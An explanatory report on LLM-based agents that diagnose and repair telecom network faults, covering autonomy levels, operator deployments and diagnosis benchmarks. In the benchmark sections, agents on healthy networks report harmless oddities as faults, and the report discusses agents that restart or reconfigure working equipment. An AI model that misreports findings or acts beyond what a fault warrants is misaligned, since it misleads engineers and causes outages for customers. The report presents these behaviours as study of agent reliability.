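# Autonomous agents that repair telecom networks: diagnosis, repairs, credentials and shared checks

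## What does a remediation agent do in a telecom network?

A remediation agent is software, built on a language model, that investigates a fault in a telecom network over several steps and then proposes or carries out a repair. Telecom operators, the companies that run mobile and fixed networks, are introducing these agents into work that engineers have long done by hand or with scripts. Engineers watch for alarms, find the equipment or setting that caused them, fix it, and check that service has returned. An agent takes over some or all of these steps, and operators differ widely in how much they let it do without a person's approval.

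### Networks, alarms and the operations centre

A mobile network has three technical parts, called domains. The radio access domain consists of the cell sites, whose antennas and base stations exchange signals with phones. The transport domain consists of the routers and links that carry traffic between sites. The core domain holds the central functions that recognise subscribers, set up their connections and pass their traffic to other networks. A video call crosses all three, so a customer whose call fails cannot tell which domain has failed, and often the operator cannot tell at first either.

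Part of the reason is that faults spread along the network's wiring. *Every Alarm Has a Cause* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026) demonstrates this with an open generator of artificial alarm data. Its simulated network connects radio sites to aggregation routers, which collect traffic from several sites and pass it to larger routers. When a card in a router fails, its ports go down, the equipment at the far end of each port loses its signal, and any service left without a path fails too. Each of these effects can raise its own alarm. The median simulated fault set off three alarms, but about a tenth set off more than 41, and the largest set off 103. The faulty resource itself raised an alarm in only 50 of 70 faults. These proportions depend on settings the researchers chose, but some missing alarms are hard to avoid in any network because a site without power cannot report the outage.

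Engineers separate root alarms, which come from the location of the fault, from derived alarms, which come from equipment affected by it. *Toward Agentic Optical Networks* (2026) gives an example in which the link between two pieces of optical equipment fails. The receiving port raises a critical loss-of-signal alarm, and equipment downstream raises further alarms about missing or invalid data, but working on that downstream equipment would not repair the link.

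Staff watch the alarms from a network operations centre, or NOC. According to the *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) from TM Forum, an industry association that publishes standards for running telecom networks, the NOC analyses problems, decides on solutions, dispatches staff and operates equipment remotely, while field engineers visit sites to install devices and replace broken boards. TM Forum's *Agentic NOC*, a description of a 2026 industry project, describes single incidents that generate thousands of alarms. Engineers correlate the alarms by hand before the teams join a conference call to fix the problem, a process that can take hours. The project promotes agents as the remedy, which gives its participants some incentive to present a bleak picture of current practice.

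The centre's main tools are its operations support systems (OSS), the software that keeps alarms, equipment inventories, service records and tickets for the whole network. Element management systems configure particular devices, such as the processing units of base stations. Martins, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Network Management*, point out that an alarm and an inventory record may name the same cell differently, and that no standard declares the two names equivalent. To find the customers behind one alarm, an application has to read the alarm system, the equipment inventory, the service inventory and the customer records, and match the identifiers between them. In the synthetic 5G network that the Ericsson researchers built, twelve such matches appeared nowhere in the published data formats, and no mechanical procedure could derive them. Engineers have traditionally written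 this knowledge into integration code. An agent must either be given it or infer it again in every investigation.

A ticket is the record that follows a problem from first report to closure. It may begin with an alarm or a customer's complaint, and it may be wrong. *FaulT-Bench* (2026) identifies tickets that name the wrong device, or report a fault in a healthy network, as a hazard missing from earlier tests of troubleshooting agents. 3GPP, which writes the technical standards for mobile networks, divides the work between alarm and repair into tasks in *Levels of autonomous network* (2022). A person or a program collects the alarms along with performance and configuration data, filters out redundant alarms, recognises that a fault exists, narrows it down to a type and an affected device, finds the root cause, lists possible repairs, chooses one and carries it out. Many repairs can be done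 remotely, such as restarting equipment, switching to backup hardware or returning to earlier software. When no backup exists and the remote options fail, somebody has to drive to the site.

### Scripts and agents

Operators automated parts of this work long before language models. A script might restart a port whenever a certain alarm appears and open a ticket if the alarm persists after five minutes. NGMN's *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026), from an alliance led by mobile operators, reports that such automation works well on repetitive tasks with clear boundaries. When an issue falls outside the rules, staff must reassess it and change the workflow or write another script. Most scripts also cover a single domain, so people have to coordinate across domains by phone and email.

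A remediation agent works in a loop. The language model receives the alarm or ticket and descriptions of the tools it can use. It picks a tool, the surrounding software runs it and returns the result, and the model chooses its next step based on that result. The software records the steps so far, known as the agent's state, so that an investigation can run for a long time without starting over. If a result contradicts the current theory, the agent can drop the theory and change its plan. *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Telecom Root Cause Analysis (RCA)* (2026) contrasts a chatbot, which has only the information in its prompt, with an agent, which can check a diagnosis against other systems, for example by running a network simulator to estimate the effect of a configuration change.

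*Networks that reason and act*, a white paper from the equipment maker Ericsson, describes the process from start to finish. A detected anomaly becomes the first instruction to a reasoning agent. The agent makes a plan using a map of the network's components and their relations, then calls on other agents that specialise in radio, transport, core or hardware. The investigation produces a list of repair actions. The operator's policies determine which of these go to agents that can act on the network and which go to engineers.

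The case for agents is strongest where the symptom and the cause lie in different domains. *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN* (2026) gives the example of a cell that loses packets because of a routing loop further up the network. A neural network that analyses only radio-channel data cannot find that loop, however well trained, but an agent with access to routing data could. Neither NGMN nor Ericsson expects agents to replace the automation that operators already own. Some radio control loops must respond within 10 milliseconds to a second, and language models are poorly suited to that. Existing controllers keep running, and agents use them as tools.

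This flexibility makes an agent less predictable than a script. A script repeats the same steps every time, including its mistakes, and an engineer can read it in advance. An agent may handle the same fault differently on two nights, and Ericsson's paper acknowledges that generative models are prone to hallucination, meaning they produce plausible but false output. How often agents find the true cause has to be measured.

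### Read, propose and execute tools

A language model by itself produces only text, so a remediation agent can learn about the network and act on it only through tools. How much harm a wrong conclusion can do depends on the kind of tool.

Read tools only fetch information, such as current alarms, the map of connections, traffic counters, a router's settings and the log of recent changes. Propose tools draft a change, such as a new configuration file or a work order, without changing the live network. Execute tools apply a change to the live network. *TeleCom-Bench* (2026), a test of language models on industrial telecom tasks, gives examples from a library of 23 functions for a base-station alarm. Its "Alarm Correlation Analyzer" is a read tool. Judging by its name, the "RANCLI Executor" sends typed commands to radio equipment, which would make it an execute tool.

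Standard management interfaces already make a similar division. Martins and colleagues describe applications reading inventories through queries and requesting changes by submitting orders. Command-line access makes the division less clear, because an operator can usually view and change a setting in the same window. An operator who wants a command-line tool to be read-only has to restrict the commands it accepts.

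Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for describing and calling tools. Ericsson suggests placing small MCP programs in front of old management systems so that agents can use them without anyone rebuilding them. This convenience also adds risk, because equipment that once required a specialist's knowledge becomes as easy to call as any other tool. NGMN asks operators to authorise any call that might affect service, keep a trace of it, be able to reverse it where necessary, and test it first, for instance on a digital twin, which is a software copy of the network.

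### Autonomy levels 0 to 5

TM Forum grades how work is divided between people and systems on a scale from 0 (manual) to 5 (fully autonomous). The scale covers five activities: execution, awareness of what is happening, analysis of why, the decision about what to do, and intent, meaning the goal the network should meet. Systems take over execution first and intent last. The examples below apply 3GPP's list of fault-management tasks to one invented fault, a base station that needs a restart because its software has frozen.

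| Level | Division of work | The frozen base station |
|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | People do everything except basic monitoring. | An engineer notices the outage, reads the logs, finds the frozen software and restarts the station. |
| 1, assisted | Systems help with execution and awareness. | Software collects the alarms and removes repeats. The engineer finds the cause and starts a prepared restart routine. |
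| 2, partial | Systems execute. They share awareness and analysis with people. | Software also recognises the fault and names the affected station. The engineer works out why it failed and orders the restart. |
| 3, conditional | Systems execute and monitor. They share analysis and decisions with people. | Software traces the failure to the frozen program under rules that engineers wrote, and selects a restart because this fault is a known one. Engineers oversee the decision. |
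| 4, high | Systems also analyse and decide. People and systems share the setting of goals. | Engineers set a target for restoring service. The system finds the cause, chooses the restart, carries it out and reports whether it met the target. |
| 5, full | Systems do everything, in all scenarios. | The system handles this fault and any other, under rules of its own making. People may supervise. |

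An agent with tools that only let it read and propose leaves the final decision to an engineer, so it is at most Level 3, however good its diagnoses are.

Announcements about these levels are easy to misread because each assessment applies to a single scenario, which TM Forum defines as one kind of operation in one domain, such as fault management in the radio network. An operator can hold Level 4 for one radio task and still run its transport network at Level 2. Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026) attributes most of the confusion about Level 4 to this narrow scope. NGMN places most operators at Levels 2 or 3 overall.

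People still take part in repairs at Level 4. TM Forum's Level 4 target for fault management keeps manual review for certain remote repairs, and when a fault needs a site visit, it requires the system only to diagnose the fault and recommend a solution. 3GPP gives human decisions precedence over the system's at every level. The levels describe who does the work, and TM Forum tracks results with separate indicators, such as the average time to repair.

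### NGMN's fault-management workflow

In August 2026 NGMN published an example of how fault management might run at Level 4. Its design has one agent for each domain and a cross-domain agent above them.

1. A customer's incident ticket reaches the cross-domain agent, which interprets the request and gives the radio domain's agent an investigation to carry out.
2. The radio agent divides the work among sub-agents. They exchange information directly, call tools and may consult a digital twin.
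3. The radio agent reports a possible root cause inside its own domain, but with limited confidence. The cross-domain agent therefore calls the core domain's agent, which delegates in the same way.
4. If the radio and core agents name different causes and recommend incompatible repairs, the cross-domain agent correlates their findings and settles the conflict under policies that the operator has set.
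5. Domain agents carry out the repair according to its risk. Low-risk steps can run automatically, while an engineer approves or supervises high-risk ones. If the repair needs hands on the equipment, field engineers do it with the help of an AI assistant.
6. The system gathers the results and verifies that service has recovered.

A domain agent can also start the process without a ticket when it detects a fault itself. If it cannot resolve the fault locally, it passes it to the cross-domain agent. NGMN holds the operator accountable for everything the agents do.

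NGMN presents the workflow to illustrate a target, not to describe a running system, and gives the least detail on the hardest step, which is settling conflicts between specialist agents. To do this well, the cross-domain agent has to weigh evidence from two specialists that may have used different data. NGMN lists the lack of standards for sharing context between agents as an open gap, and warns that agents in different domains may work against each other. The choice of which specialists to consult matters as much. NGMN's design includes a transport agent, but its worked example consults only the radio and core agents. If the cause were in transport, both agents could return plausible but wrong answers.

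### A constructed example: forty sites and one router

In this invented example, made up of ordinary events, one hundred cell sites send their traffic through the same transport router. At 02:10, during planned maintenance, a technician edits the router's list of permitted VLANs, the labels that keep streams of traffic separate on a shared link. The new list omits the label that forty of the sites use to reach the core, so those sites stop serving phones. The other sixty use a different label and keep working. Management traffic has its own label, which is still on the list, so the forty base stations can still send alarms and accept commands.

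By 02:12 the operations centre has forty radio alarms, each for a cell that is out of service because it has lost its connection to the core. The router raises no alarm, because its power, links and processor are healthy and it is forwarding traffic as its new settings specify. Someone opens a ticket titled "radio outage, forty sites". The transport team's change log lists the maintenance under the router's name, which appears in none of the radio alarms, and the technician has closed the job as successful. (In Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's simulated data, a change record marked as failed always precedes a configuration fault, but the agent has no such clue here.) Thirty-four of the forty sites also received a radio software update the previous evening, which could mislead the agent.

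An agent that looks only at radio data will probably blame the update, because it is recent and covers most of the affected sites, and the alarms come from the radio domain. Rolling back the software and restarting the base stations would not restore service, because the path to the core would still be closed. It would also waste time and add a second change that engineers would have to account for.

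The agent might instead treat the dead cells as a coverage problem and extend the reach of neighbouring cells to fill the gap. TM Forum's *Level 4 autonomy starts with showing the value* describes a project in which agents trigger this kind of compensation automatically. The compensation may keep some customers connected for a while, but it does not restore the forty sites.

Even if the agent suspects the router, it could still fail to fix the problem. It might rule the router out because sixty other sites behind it work normally. Or it might restart the router, which would cut off those sixty sites and, if the technician saved the new settings, reload the same faulty list.

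The evidence needed to choose between these theories is spread across several systems. Six of the failed sites never received the software update, so the update cannot explain the whole outage. The map of connections shows that all forty failed sites depend on one router and one VLAN label, while the sixty working sites use another label. The change log records an edit to that router two minutes before the alarms. Comparing the router's settings before and after 02:10 shows the missing entry. The *Agentic NOC* project uses real operator data to study the same kind of question, namely whether an apparent radio fault is caused by a fault in transport.

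To repair the fault, the agent only needs to put the missing label back on the list on that one router. Reverting the router's entire configuration would probably restore service too, but it would also undo any changes the technician made on purpose. After the repair, the agent should confirm that the forty alarms have cleared and that traffic at those sites is back to its usual level. It should also check the other sixty sites, because their label is on the list it just edited.

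## How much do operators let agents do without a person?

Some operators let agents change the live network without human approval, but only for certain kinds of routine problems. In other cases, agents look for faults and recommend repairs, and engineers decide whether to make them. Pearce (2026), in *Autonomous networks are one thing*, says that agents are currently used to analyze and recommend, and that the longer-term ambition is for them to act without human intervention. The table compares six systems from 2025 and 2026.

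| System | Domain | What the agents can do | Who approves changes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Telekom, RAN Guardian | Radio access | Read, propose and execute | Agents act alone; staff monitor them | Daily use in Germany |
| Deutsche Telekom, network-wide agents | Radio access, transport and core | Read and propose; execute in some cases | People approve critical changes | Expansion under way |
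| Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison | Radio access and transport | Read, propose and execute | Agents act alone on routine faults; staff take the exceptions | Daily use |
| Telstra with Red Hat | Cloud servers that run network functions | Read, propose and execute | Software policies authorise each action | Proof of concept on live infrastructure |
| Nokia with Google Cloud | Networks that operators monitor with Nokia's software | Read and propose | Engineers | Product, with a staged release from September 2026 |
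| Orange, troubleshooting agent | Radio access, transport and core | Read | No changes to approve | Proof of concept |

The performance figures for these systems come from the operators or from companies that sell to them. None of the published accounts gives the number of repairs that made a fault worse or broke something that was working.

### Agents that act on the live network

Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian has been running in Germany since November 2025, according to Geelen's company announcement, *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience*. It mainly prepares the radio network for crowds. Geelen's launch statement describes three agents that work in sequence. The first searches online directories and social media for upcoming public events and estimates their size and location. The second checks whether nearby antennas can carry the expected traffic,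 watches them during the event and recommends measures if they fill up. The third carries out the measures, for example by reallocating network resources or adjusting configurations, and records the outcome.

Deutsche Telekom's network agents can choose only from a finite list of actions that the operator considers safe, according to Ahmed Hafez, a senior vice president responsible for AI in its networks. He spoke at a 2025 industry forum, covered in TelecomTV's *Deutsche Telekom outlines rapid progress towards being AI native*. The agents make most decisions themselves, but a human team reviews what they do, and staff can stop them at any point. A fixed list rules out the wildest mistakes, but an agent can still pick the wrong site or the wrong moment, and moving capacity to one cell may take it from another that needed it.

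In its first month, RAN Guardian triggered more than 100 actions at Christmas markets. During the Carnival season in February 2026, it checked 611 mobile sites that served about 130 events. Only five sites, fewer than 1%, reached peak load, and the agent adjusted all five. These results are good signs that the system works in daily operation, but they are little evidence of how well it repairs faults, because they involve crowded cells rather than broken ones. Deutsche Telekom has also not published a comparison with similar sites that the agent left alone.

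The operator's best-known figure is a cut of more than 95% in the time needed to manage a major event, from hours to around a minute. At launch it gave a different comparison, from roughly an hour to a few minutes, but the two may refer to different tasks. The operator didn't say in either case when timing starts and stops, so the percentage is hard to compare with other operators' repair times.

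Deutsche Telekom is extending the approach to the rest of the network through a system called MINDR. The company's factsheet, *MINDR* (2026), describes agents that test theories about the root cause together and then "recommend or initiate corrective actions where appropriate". In early 2026 the company expected the first production releases later that year. In October, Tomás (2026) reported in *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation* that the company would keep human approval for critical changes. How much this restrains the agents depends on which changes count as critical. Restarting a core function that serves a whole region presumably would, but a small adjustment at one cell might not. The definition of a critical change may also need frequent review, since an executive told RCR Wireless News in *Deutsche Telekom puts AI focus on customer services, network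 operations* that new capabilities would arrive every six to nine months.

Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian operator, gives agents a larger share of ordinary fault work. TM Forum's *IOH automates wireless access fault resolution with agentic AI* describes a network of more than 55,000 base stations, with equipment from over 15 suppliers. The network produces about 5 million alarms a day and has 200 to 300 configuration changes a night. Construction work cuts more than 100 fibre cables on many days, and power failures are common outside the big cities. If staff mistake a power failure for a cut cable, they send the wrong crew.

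Indosat's monitoring agent groups related alarms and uses a digital twin of the radio, microwave and IP networks to trace each fault to its source. The operator attributes roughly 80% of service-affecting incidents to these networks. A fault-handling agent then runs diagnostic commands on the equipment, looks up standard repair procedures and, where feasible, applies the repair automatically. The system closes the ticket once it confirms that service is back. People handle exceptions and on-site work. TM Forum's account does not mention agents testing repairs on the twin first.

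Field engineers at Indosat have a separate assistant that takes questions in ordinary language, runs commands on the live equipment and summarises the answer. The published examples are all checks, such as confirming that an alarm has cleared, but TM Forum does not say in its account whether the operator blocks commands that change settings.

Indosat says agents resolve up to 85% of common wireless access faults in a single step, without human involvement. This self-reported figure is a best case and covers only common faults in one part of the network. It presumably excludes the daily fibre cuts, which are among the operator's most frequent problems, because agents can't splice cable. TM Forum's account doesn't include the number of faults behind the percentage or the share that scripts or remote staff fixed in one step before the agents arrived.

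An accurate success rate can still mislead if the operator doesn't also count harmful repairs. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 repairs and 850 succeed. Its success rate is 85% whether the other 150 have no effect or cause new faults. If they have no effect, engineers have 150 tickets to work through. But if ten of them each take a working router out of service, the operator also has ten new outages, some perhaps larger than the faults the agent was trying to fix.

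Indosat also says that the agents cut the volume of raw alarms by up to 95%, which would still leave 250,000 a day. It does not say how often the filter discards an alarm that mattered. It estimates that agents do about 20% of operational work, which is a better measure of how much work people have handed over than the 85% figure. The two figures are compatible, because common faults may be quick to fix and operations include much other work.

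### Telstra's trial of automatic repair

Telstra, in Australia, has let an agent carry out a repair without an engineer, but only as a proof of concept. The agent worked on the cloud infrastructure beneath the network, the servers that run network functions as software. Telstra (2026) reports that the system detected an unplanned outage in a live environment and moved critical network applications to healthy hardware in minutes rather than hours.

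Red Hat, which supplied the software platform and wrote its account with a Telstra engineer, describes two phases. In the first, an assistant gathered data from several suppliers' systems and answered engineers' questions. In the second, the agent chose a remedy itself and triggered Ansible, a widely used conventional automation tool, to apply it. Ansible allowed the action only if written policies and the agent's access rights permitted it, and kept an audit trail. The task suited automation because healthy spare hardware was available and moving an application to it is a well-understood operation.

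Red Hat concludes that a fully autonomous network is "both practical and achievable", but one outage is weak evidence for this, since a system that failed half the time would have an even chance of passing a single test. The "hours" in the comparison appear to be the usual length of a manual investigation, as neither company reports that engineers worked on the same outage in parallel. The trial does show that the connection from diagnosis to execution works on real infrastructure. In November 2026, RCR Wireless News' *Ericsson and Telstra put intent and knowledge at the center* still described operators as moving gradually from automation to autonomy.

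### Agents that diagnose and recommend

Nokia's agents recommend repairs but don't carry them out. Google Cloud (2026) announced in June that Nokia would add six agents, built with Google's Gemini models, to its Assurance Center software. Fierce Network's *Nokia, Google Cloud unleash Gemini-powered AI agents to fix telco network headaches* describes a router agent that coordinates five others. Those five analyse alarms, choose the performance indicators to examine, separate real anomalies from false alarms, recommend repairs and produce dashboards. Nokia planned to offer the router and alarm agents from September 2026 and the other four, including the repair agent, in later updates. According to the trade publication Capacity, the repair agent only gives advice, and engineers keep final approval over critical control points.

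TeckNexus' *AI Agents Solved Telecom's Automation Problem*, a trade blog post, makes a much larger claim about this product. It says Nokia's agents cut fault-resolution times by more than half, and sometimes by as much as 80%, but it doesn't name an operator, a type of fault or a baseline. Because a person still has to approve the repair, it also matters whether the measured time includes the wait for approval. The figure is not a sound basis for deciding how much authority to give an agent.

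French operator Orange has been more reserved about its results. TM Forum's *Why Orange is treading carefully with agentic AI* describes a proof of concept in which an agent investigated a customer's poor connection. The agent asked for the customer's phone number, used core network data to find the cell the phone was using, checked that cell, and traced the problem to a transport link. The investigation crossed all three domains but needed only read tools. Philippe Ensarguet, Orange's vice president for software engineering, said the technology worked but called the path to production "still quite a long journey". His main worry was security, because such an agent is an entry point to the deepest parts of the network.

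*Prioritise AI outcomes over agent numbers, says Orange* (Tomás, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Orange was applying agents to incident management, 5G security, cloud operations and radio energy saving. Ensarguet described four stages: assistance, supervised agents, autonomy within fixed bounds, and coordination across domains. He did not say which stage each use had reached. In September, RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network* (2026) reported that he wants operators to earn trust and prove business value at each stage before moving to the next. Ensarguet also wants operators to decide how they will measure results before they deploy an agent, and to be able to show which decisions the AI changed, which operational measures improved as a result, and what that was worth. None of the headline figures above is supported by all three.

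### What operators mean by Level 4

TM Forum scores one scenario at a time, so a Level 4 claim means little unless it names the scenario. The first Level 4 certification went to Denmark's TDC NET for saving energy in its radio network, according to Converge Digest. The system cut the energy needed to transmit a gigabyte by about 5% in the part of the network where it ran. Thailand's True holds two Level 4 certificates, and TelecomTV's *Thai telco True boasts level 4 automation* reports that one is also for energy saving. DNB, Malaysia's state-owned 5G wholesaler, has a Level 4 validation for service assurance. TelecomTV's *DNB and Ericsson secure TM Forum's world-first validation of Level 4 autonomy* reports that the score applies only to managing throughput, the rate at which the network delivers data. DNB's case is the closest of the three to fault repair because its system finds and resolves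 performance problems. Fierce Network's *Here's how Malaysia's DNB got to Level 4 network autonomy* reports that the system had been active for two years.

Energy saving is a sensible place to begin. True's system puts unused base stations to sleep and wakes them as soon as demand appears, so a wrong decision is usually quick to reverse. But a wrong change to a transport router can cut off the connection engineers need to correct it. A Level 4 certificate for energy saving is therefore weak evidence that the same operator could safely automate repairs.

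Operators make more cautious claims about fault management. *Making autonomous networks real* (2026), from the mobile operators' association GSMA, reports a score of 3.4 for Vodafone in handling faults and incidents across domains. NGMN treats such decimals as steps from Level 3 to Level 4. In 2025 TM Forum described China Mobile as "nearing" Level 4 in fault management for its radio network, according to Fierce Network's *TM Forum launches first industry validation for autonomous network progress*. A summary in ovr.news' *TM Forum Tracks Telco Network Autonomy* (2026) states that by May 2026 China Mobile had deployed autonomous fault management in regions with 660 million subscribers.

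China Mobile also reports an 80% reduction in major network faults, in the same 2025 announcement carried by Pipeline. In principle this is a better measure than repair speed, because it would include major outages caused by agents. But the announcement does not give a starting year or define a major fault, and it does not separate the effect of automation from that of newer equipment or better maintenance.

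Telefónica makes a broader claim. TelecomLead's *Telefonica advances AI-powered networks with 12 Level 4 autonomous network use cases* reports that the company ended 2025 with 12 Level 4 use cases in operation across Spain, Germany and Brazil. This claim is harder to interpret because the count does not show what share of each country's network operations the use cases cover.

These claims are consistent with NGMN's statement that most operators work at Level 2 or 3, because one network can operate at several levels at once. Operators have automated one domain and one task at a time, with equipment of different ages from different suppliers, and they invest first in the scenarios that promise the best return. For example, an operator with one scenario at Level 4, four at Level 3 and five at Level 2 could truthfully announce that it has reached Level 4, although its average is 2.6. NGMN puts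 fault management in the core network generally at Level 3, and notes that human oversight of major decisions adds delay.

Other estimates differ because they measure different things. According to the ovr.news summary, TM Forum places the industry as a whole between levels 1.5 and 2.1, lower than NGMN's description. An article by the consultancy Bain found that 20% of surveyed operators rated themselves at level 4 or 5 in select domains. The survey figure reflects each operator's strongest areas.

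Some operators do not want Level 4 throughout their networks. TelcoTitans' *Pragmatic Orange picks its way towards 'high-value' network autonomy* quotes Roberto Kung of Sofrecom, a consultancy in the Orange group, as saying in 2025 that "we don't want to be Level 4 everywhere". He wanted a business case before each increase in autonomy, so an operator with a low level in some scenario may have chosen it rather than fallen behind.

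The scores are also open to dispute. According to a later Bain article, 45 operators have used TM Forum's tool to assess themselves in at least one scenario, and about 55% of all assessments concern faults. TM Forum has validated and published only around 40 assessments, from 13 operators. Operators have little reason to publish their weakest scenarios, so the published results probably make the industry look better than it is. Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* reports that TM Forum found the tool's criteria too subjective and high-level and is working on improvements.

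## How reliably do agents find the cause of a fault?

In public tests, agents usually notice that a network has a fault, but on the harder tests the best agents name the exact cause only about half the time. Agents do much better on small networks when given an accurate description of the symptoms, and worse when the network has no fault. These tests are better evidence about diagnosis than operators' repair figures, because the researchers know the right answer in every case and publish their scoring methods.

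### From alarms to a cause

An agent usually starts an investigation by grouping alarms that arrived close together and removing repeats. It then uses the map of connections to look for equipment that the affected sites share and the healthy sites do not. This normally leaves several possible causes.

To choose between the rival theories, the agent needs a query for which they predict different answers. In the example of the forty sites and one router, the agent could check whether sites without the software update had also failed, which might rule out the update as the cause. Rereading the radio alarms would not help, because both theories predict the same alarms.

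*Large Language Models (LLMs) for Telecom Root Cause Analysis (RCA)* describes a method for explaining slow 5G connections that starts with eight possible causes and runs four checks, such as whether the phone was moving too fast or was too far from the antenna. A positive result identifies the cause, and a negative result rules out one candidate. If all eight causes are equally likely, the first check reduces the number of candidates to an average of 6.25. All four checks together identify the cause half the time and leave four candidates otherwise, an average of 2.5.

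*Towards a Playground to Democratize Experimentation and Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) includes a complete investigation by an agent built on the model DeepSeek-R1. The researchers made one link lose packets in an emulated network of four switches and gave the agent no hint about the cause. The agent first tested which computers could reach each other. Computer 1 reached computer 2 without loss but lost every packet to computer 3, which left two suspect links. The agent then read the packet counters on the switches and, after 15 steps, traced the problem to switch 3. The researchers counted this as a success. But they had put the loss on the path from switch 1 to switch 3, and the agent reported loss in the opposite direction, so someone repairing the link from that report might have started at the wrong end.

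The agent also has to decide when to stop investigating. It can stop when one theory explains all the symptoms and the others have failed a test. It should also stop if it finds that the reported symptom does not exist. If none of its permitted queries can distinguish between the remaining theories, it should hand the case to an engineer.

### Detecting, locating and explaining a fault

Researchers score three tasks separately. Detection means deciding whether anything is wrong. Localisation means naming the faulty device and the affected part of it. Root-cause analysis means saying why it failed. Suppose a router has the wrong area number in OSPF, a protocol routers use to share routes. An agent that reports "a routing problem somewhere" has detected the fault. An agent that names the router and its OSPF process has located it. To show an engineer what to change, the agent must also identify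 the root cause, which is the wrong area number.

*A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* (Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) introduces NIKA, the largest public test of these tasks. Its 640 incidents combine 54 kinds of fault with five network scenarios, which range from data centres to internet providers. The faults include broken links, wrong settings, overloaded equipment and attacks. NIKA emulates a network, injects a fault and gives the agent more than 30 tools for investigating it. The researchers tested three models on 150 incidents, twice each.

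| Model | Detected the fault | Located it | Named the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.0% | 68.7% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 74.0% | 36.0% | 22.0% |
| GPT-OSS:20B | 19.0% | 5.5% | 5.5% |

The models rarely had trouble using the tools. Fewer than 1% of GPT-5's tool calls failed, so most of its mistakes came from what it chose to check and how it interpreted the results. It located 97% of link failures but only 58% of faults in which traffic or programs competed for limited resources. For these resource conflicts, it often gave a vague answer such as "transient congestion", even when counters of corrupted or dropped packets indicated a more specific cause.

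As the average network grew from 11 devices to 101, detection stayed fairly stable, but localisation and root-cause analysis got worse. The symptoms remained visible, but the agent had more places to look for the cause. Operators' networks have far more than 101 devices.

Newer models have the same difficulty. Hè (2026), in *Let AI Agents Translate Networks, Not Reason About Them*, moved NIKA's faults into an emulated network of 1,191 devices and scored localisation from 0 to 1, with deductions for missing a faulty device or blaming a healthy one. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.67 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.41. Hè then gave the agents a tool that stores the network's behaviour as logical rules and works out their consequences. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose to 0.76 overall, and from 0.59 to 0.82 on incidents whose symptoms appeared far from the cause. This suggests that agents lose track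 of long chains of cause and effect, which conventional software can follow reliably.

Specialised systems may do better on the networks they were built for. Wang and colleagues cite a result in which BiAn, which Alibaba Cloud uses to help its engineers, named the right device in 95.5% of 357 incidents. GPT-5's 68.7% is much lower, but it comes from different incidents. BiAn's figure also covers only locating the fault, and the data behind it are not public.

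### Tickets that are wrong

Every incident in NIKA contains a fault, so an agent that always reported one would score 100% on detection. GPT-5's 89% therefore does not measure false alarms. *FaulT-Bench* tests for them with 200 scenarios on eight emulated networks of 4 to 32 devices. Some tickets are accurate, some report a fault that does not exist, and others name the wrong device or the wrong cause. Three agents ran every scenario three times: Claude Code, a general agent from Anthropic; SADE, which adds troubleshooting playbooks to the same Claude model; and NIKA's own agent, which uses GPT-5. Another language model graded the answers, with 70% of the score for the diagnosis and 30% for the explanation.

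| Ticket | Scenarios | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 80 | 0.93 |
| Blames a healthy device for a real fault | 24 | 0.96 |
| Gives the wrong cause for a real fault | 24 | 0.91 |
| Reports a fault that does not exist | 72 | 0.82 |

Wrong tickets had little effect on diagnosis when the network had a real fault, because the agents found evidence that contradicted the ticket. GPT-5 scored 0.94 on accurate tickets, far above its 55% for naming causes in NIKA. In the ticket test, the ticket gave GPT-5 a place to start, most of the networks were small, and the grading allowed partial credit.

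The agents did worse on healthy networks. Claude Code reported a fault in 11% of its answers, the GPT-5 agent in 16% and SADE in 24%. They usually established that the reported symptom was absent, but then kept looking until they found a harmless oddity and reported it as the cause. The researchers conclude that the agents lack a criterion for deciding that nothing is wrong. They also suggest that SADE's playbooks gave it more ways to find something to report as a fault. The playbooks brought no visible benefit. Claude Code on its own scored higher than SADE on all four kinds of ticket, although it more often ran out of turns without answering.

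Vague tickets made false alarms much more common. The researchers rewrote the 72 false tickets in different styles and left the networks unchanged. When a non-technical customer confidently blamed a particular component, the agents reported a fault in 16% of answers. This rose to 35% when the same customer sounded unsure, and to 47% when the ticket also left out addresses and device names. On that last version, Claude Code reported a fault in 74% of its answers and gave no answer in about half of its runs. Vague complaints contain no definite claim that an agent can test and reject. Operators could probably prevent some false alarms by asking customers for a time, a place and a device before an agent starts work.

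Hè's results on healthy networks are worse. Without the extra tool, the leading models reported a fault in almost all of the 40 healthy scenarios. The tool cut false alarms by a factor of two to three, which would still leave them on a third to a half of healthy networks. Network size may partly explain the difference from *FaulT-Bench*, since a network of over a thousand devices contains more harmless oddities. An agent that monitors a network with no ticket to direct it would face this problem constantly.

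When an agent has only read tools, blaming a healthy device wastes an engineer's time. An agent that also has execute tools can restart or reconfigure equipment that customers are using and cause an outage. A restart may also erase logs that engineers need. If the original complaint came from a faulty phone, changing the network equipment won't fix it, and the agent may move on to another healthy device.

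The share of repairs made on healthy networks depends on how many tickets are false. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 tickets, half of them about real faults. It reports a fault for every real one and for 17% of the false ones, which was the three agents' average rate on ordinary false tickets. If it acts on every diagnosis, 85 of its 585 repairs, about 15%, will be on healthy networks. If only 200 of the tickets are about real faults, the figure rises to 136 of 336, or 40%, even though the agent is no worse at diagnosis.

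### Tests built for telecom

NIKA and *FaulT-Bench* cover general computer networks. *CTBench* (Yan, Dai and colleagues, 2026), built by a team mostly from Huawei, is closer to an operator's transport network and has 126 root-cause tasks based on real maintenance cases. The agent types commands and receives output recorded from equipment by makers including Huawei, Cisco and H3C. An answer counts as correct only if it lists every fault with the right device, component and cause.

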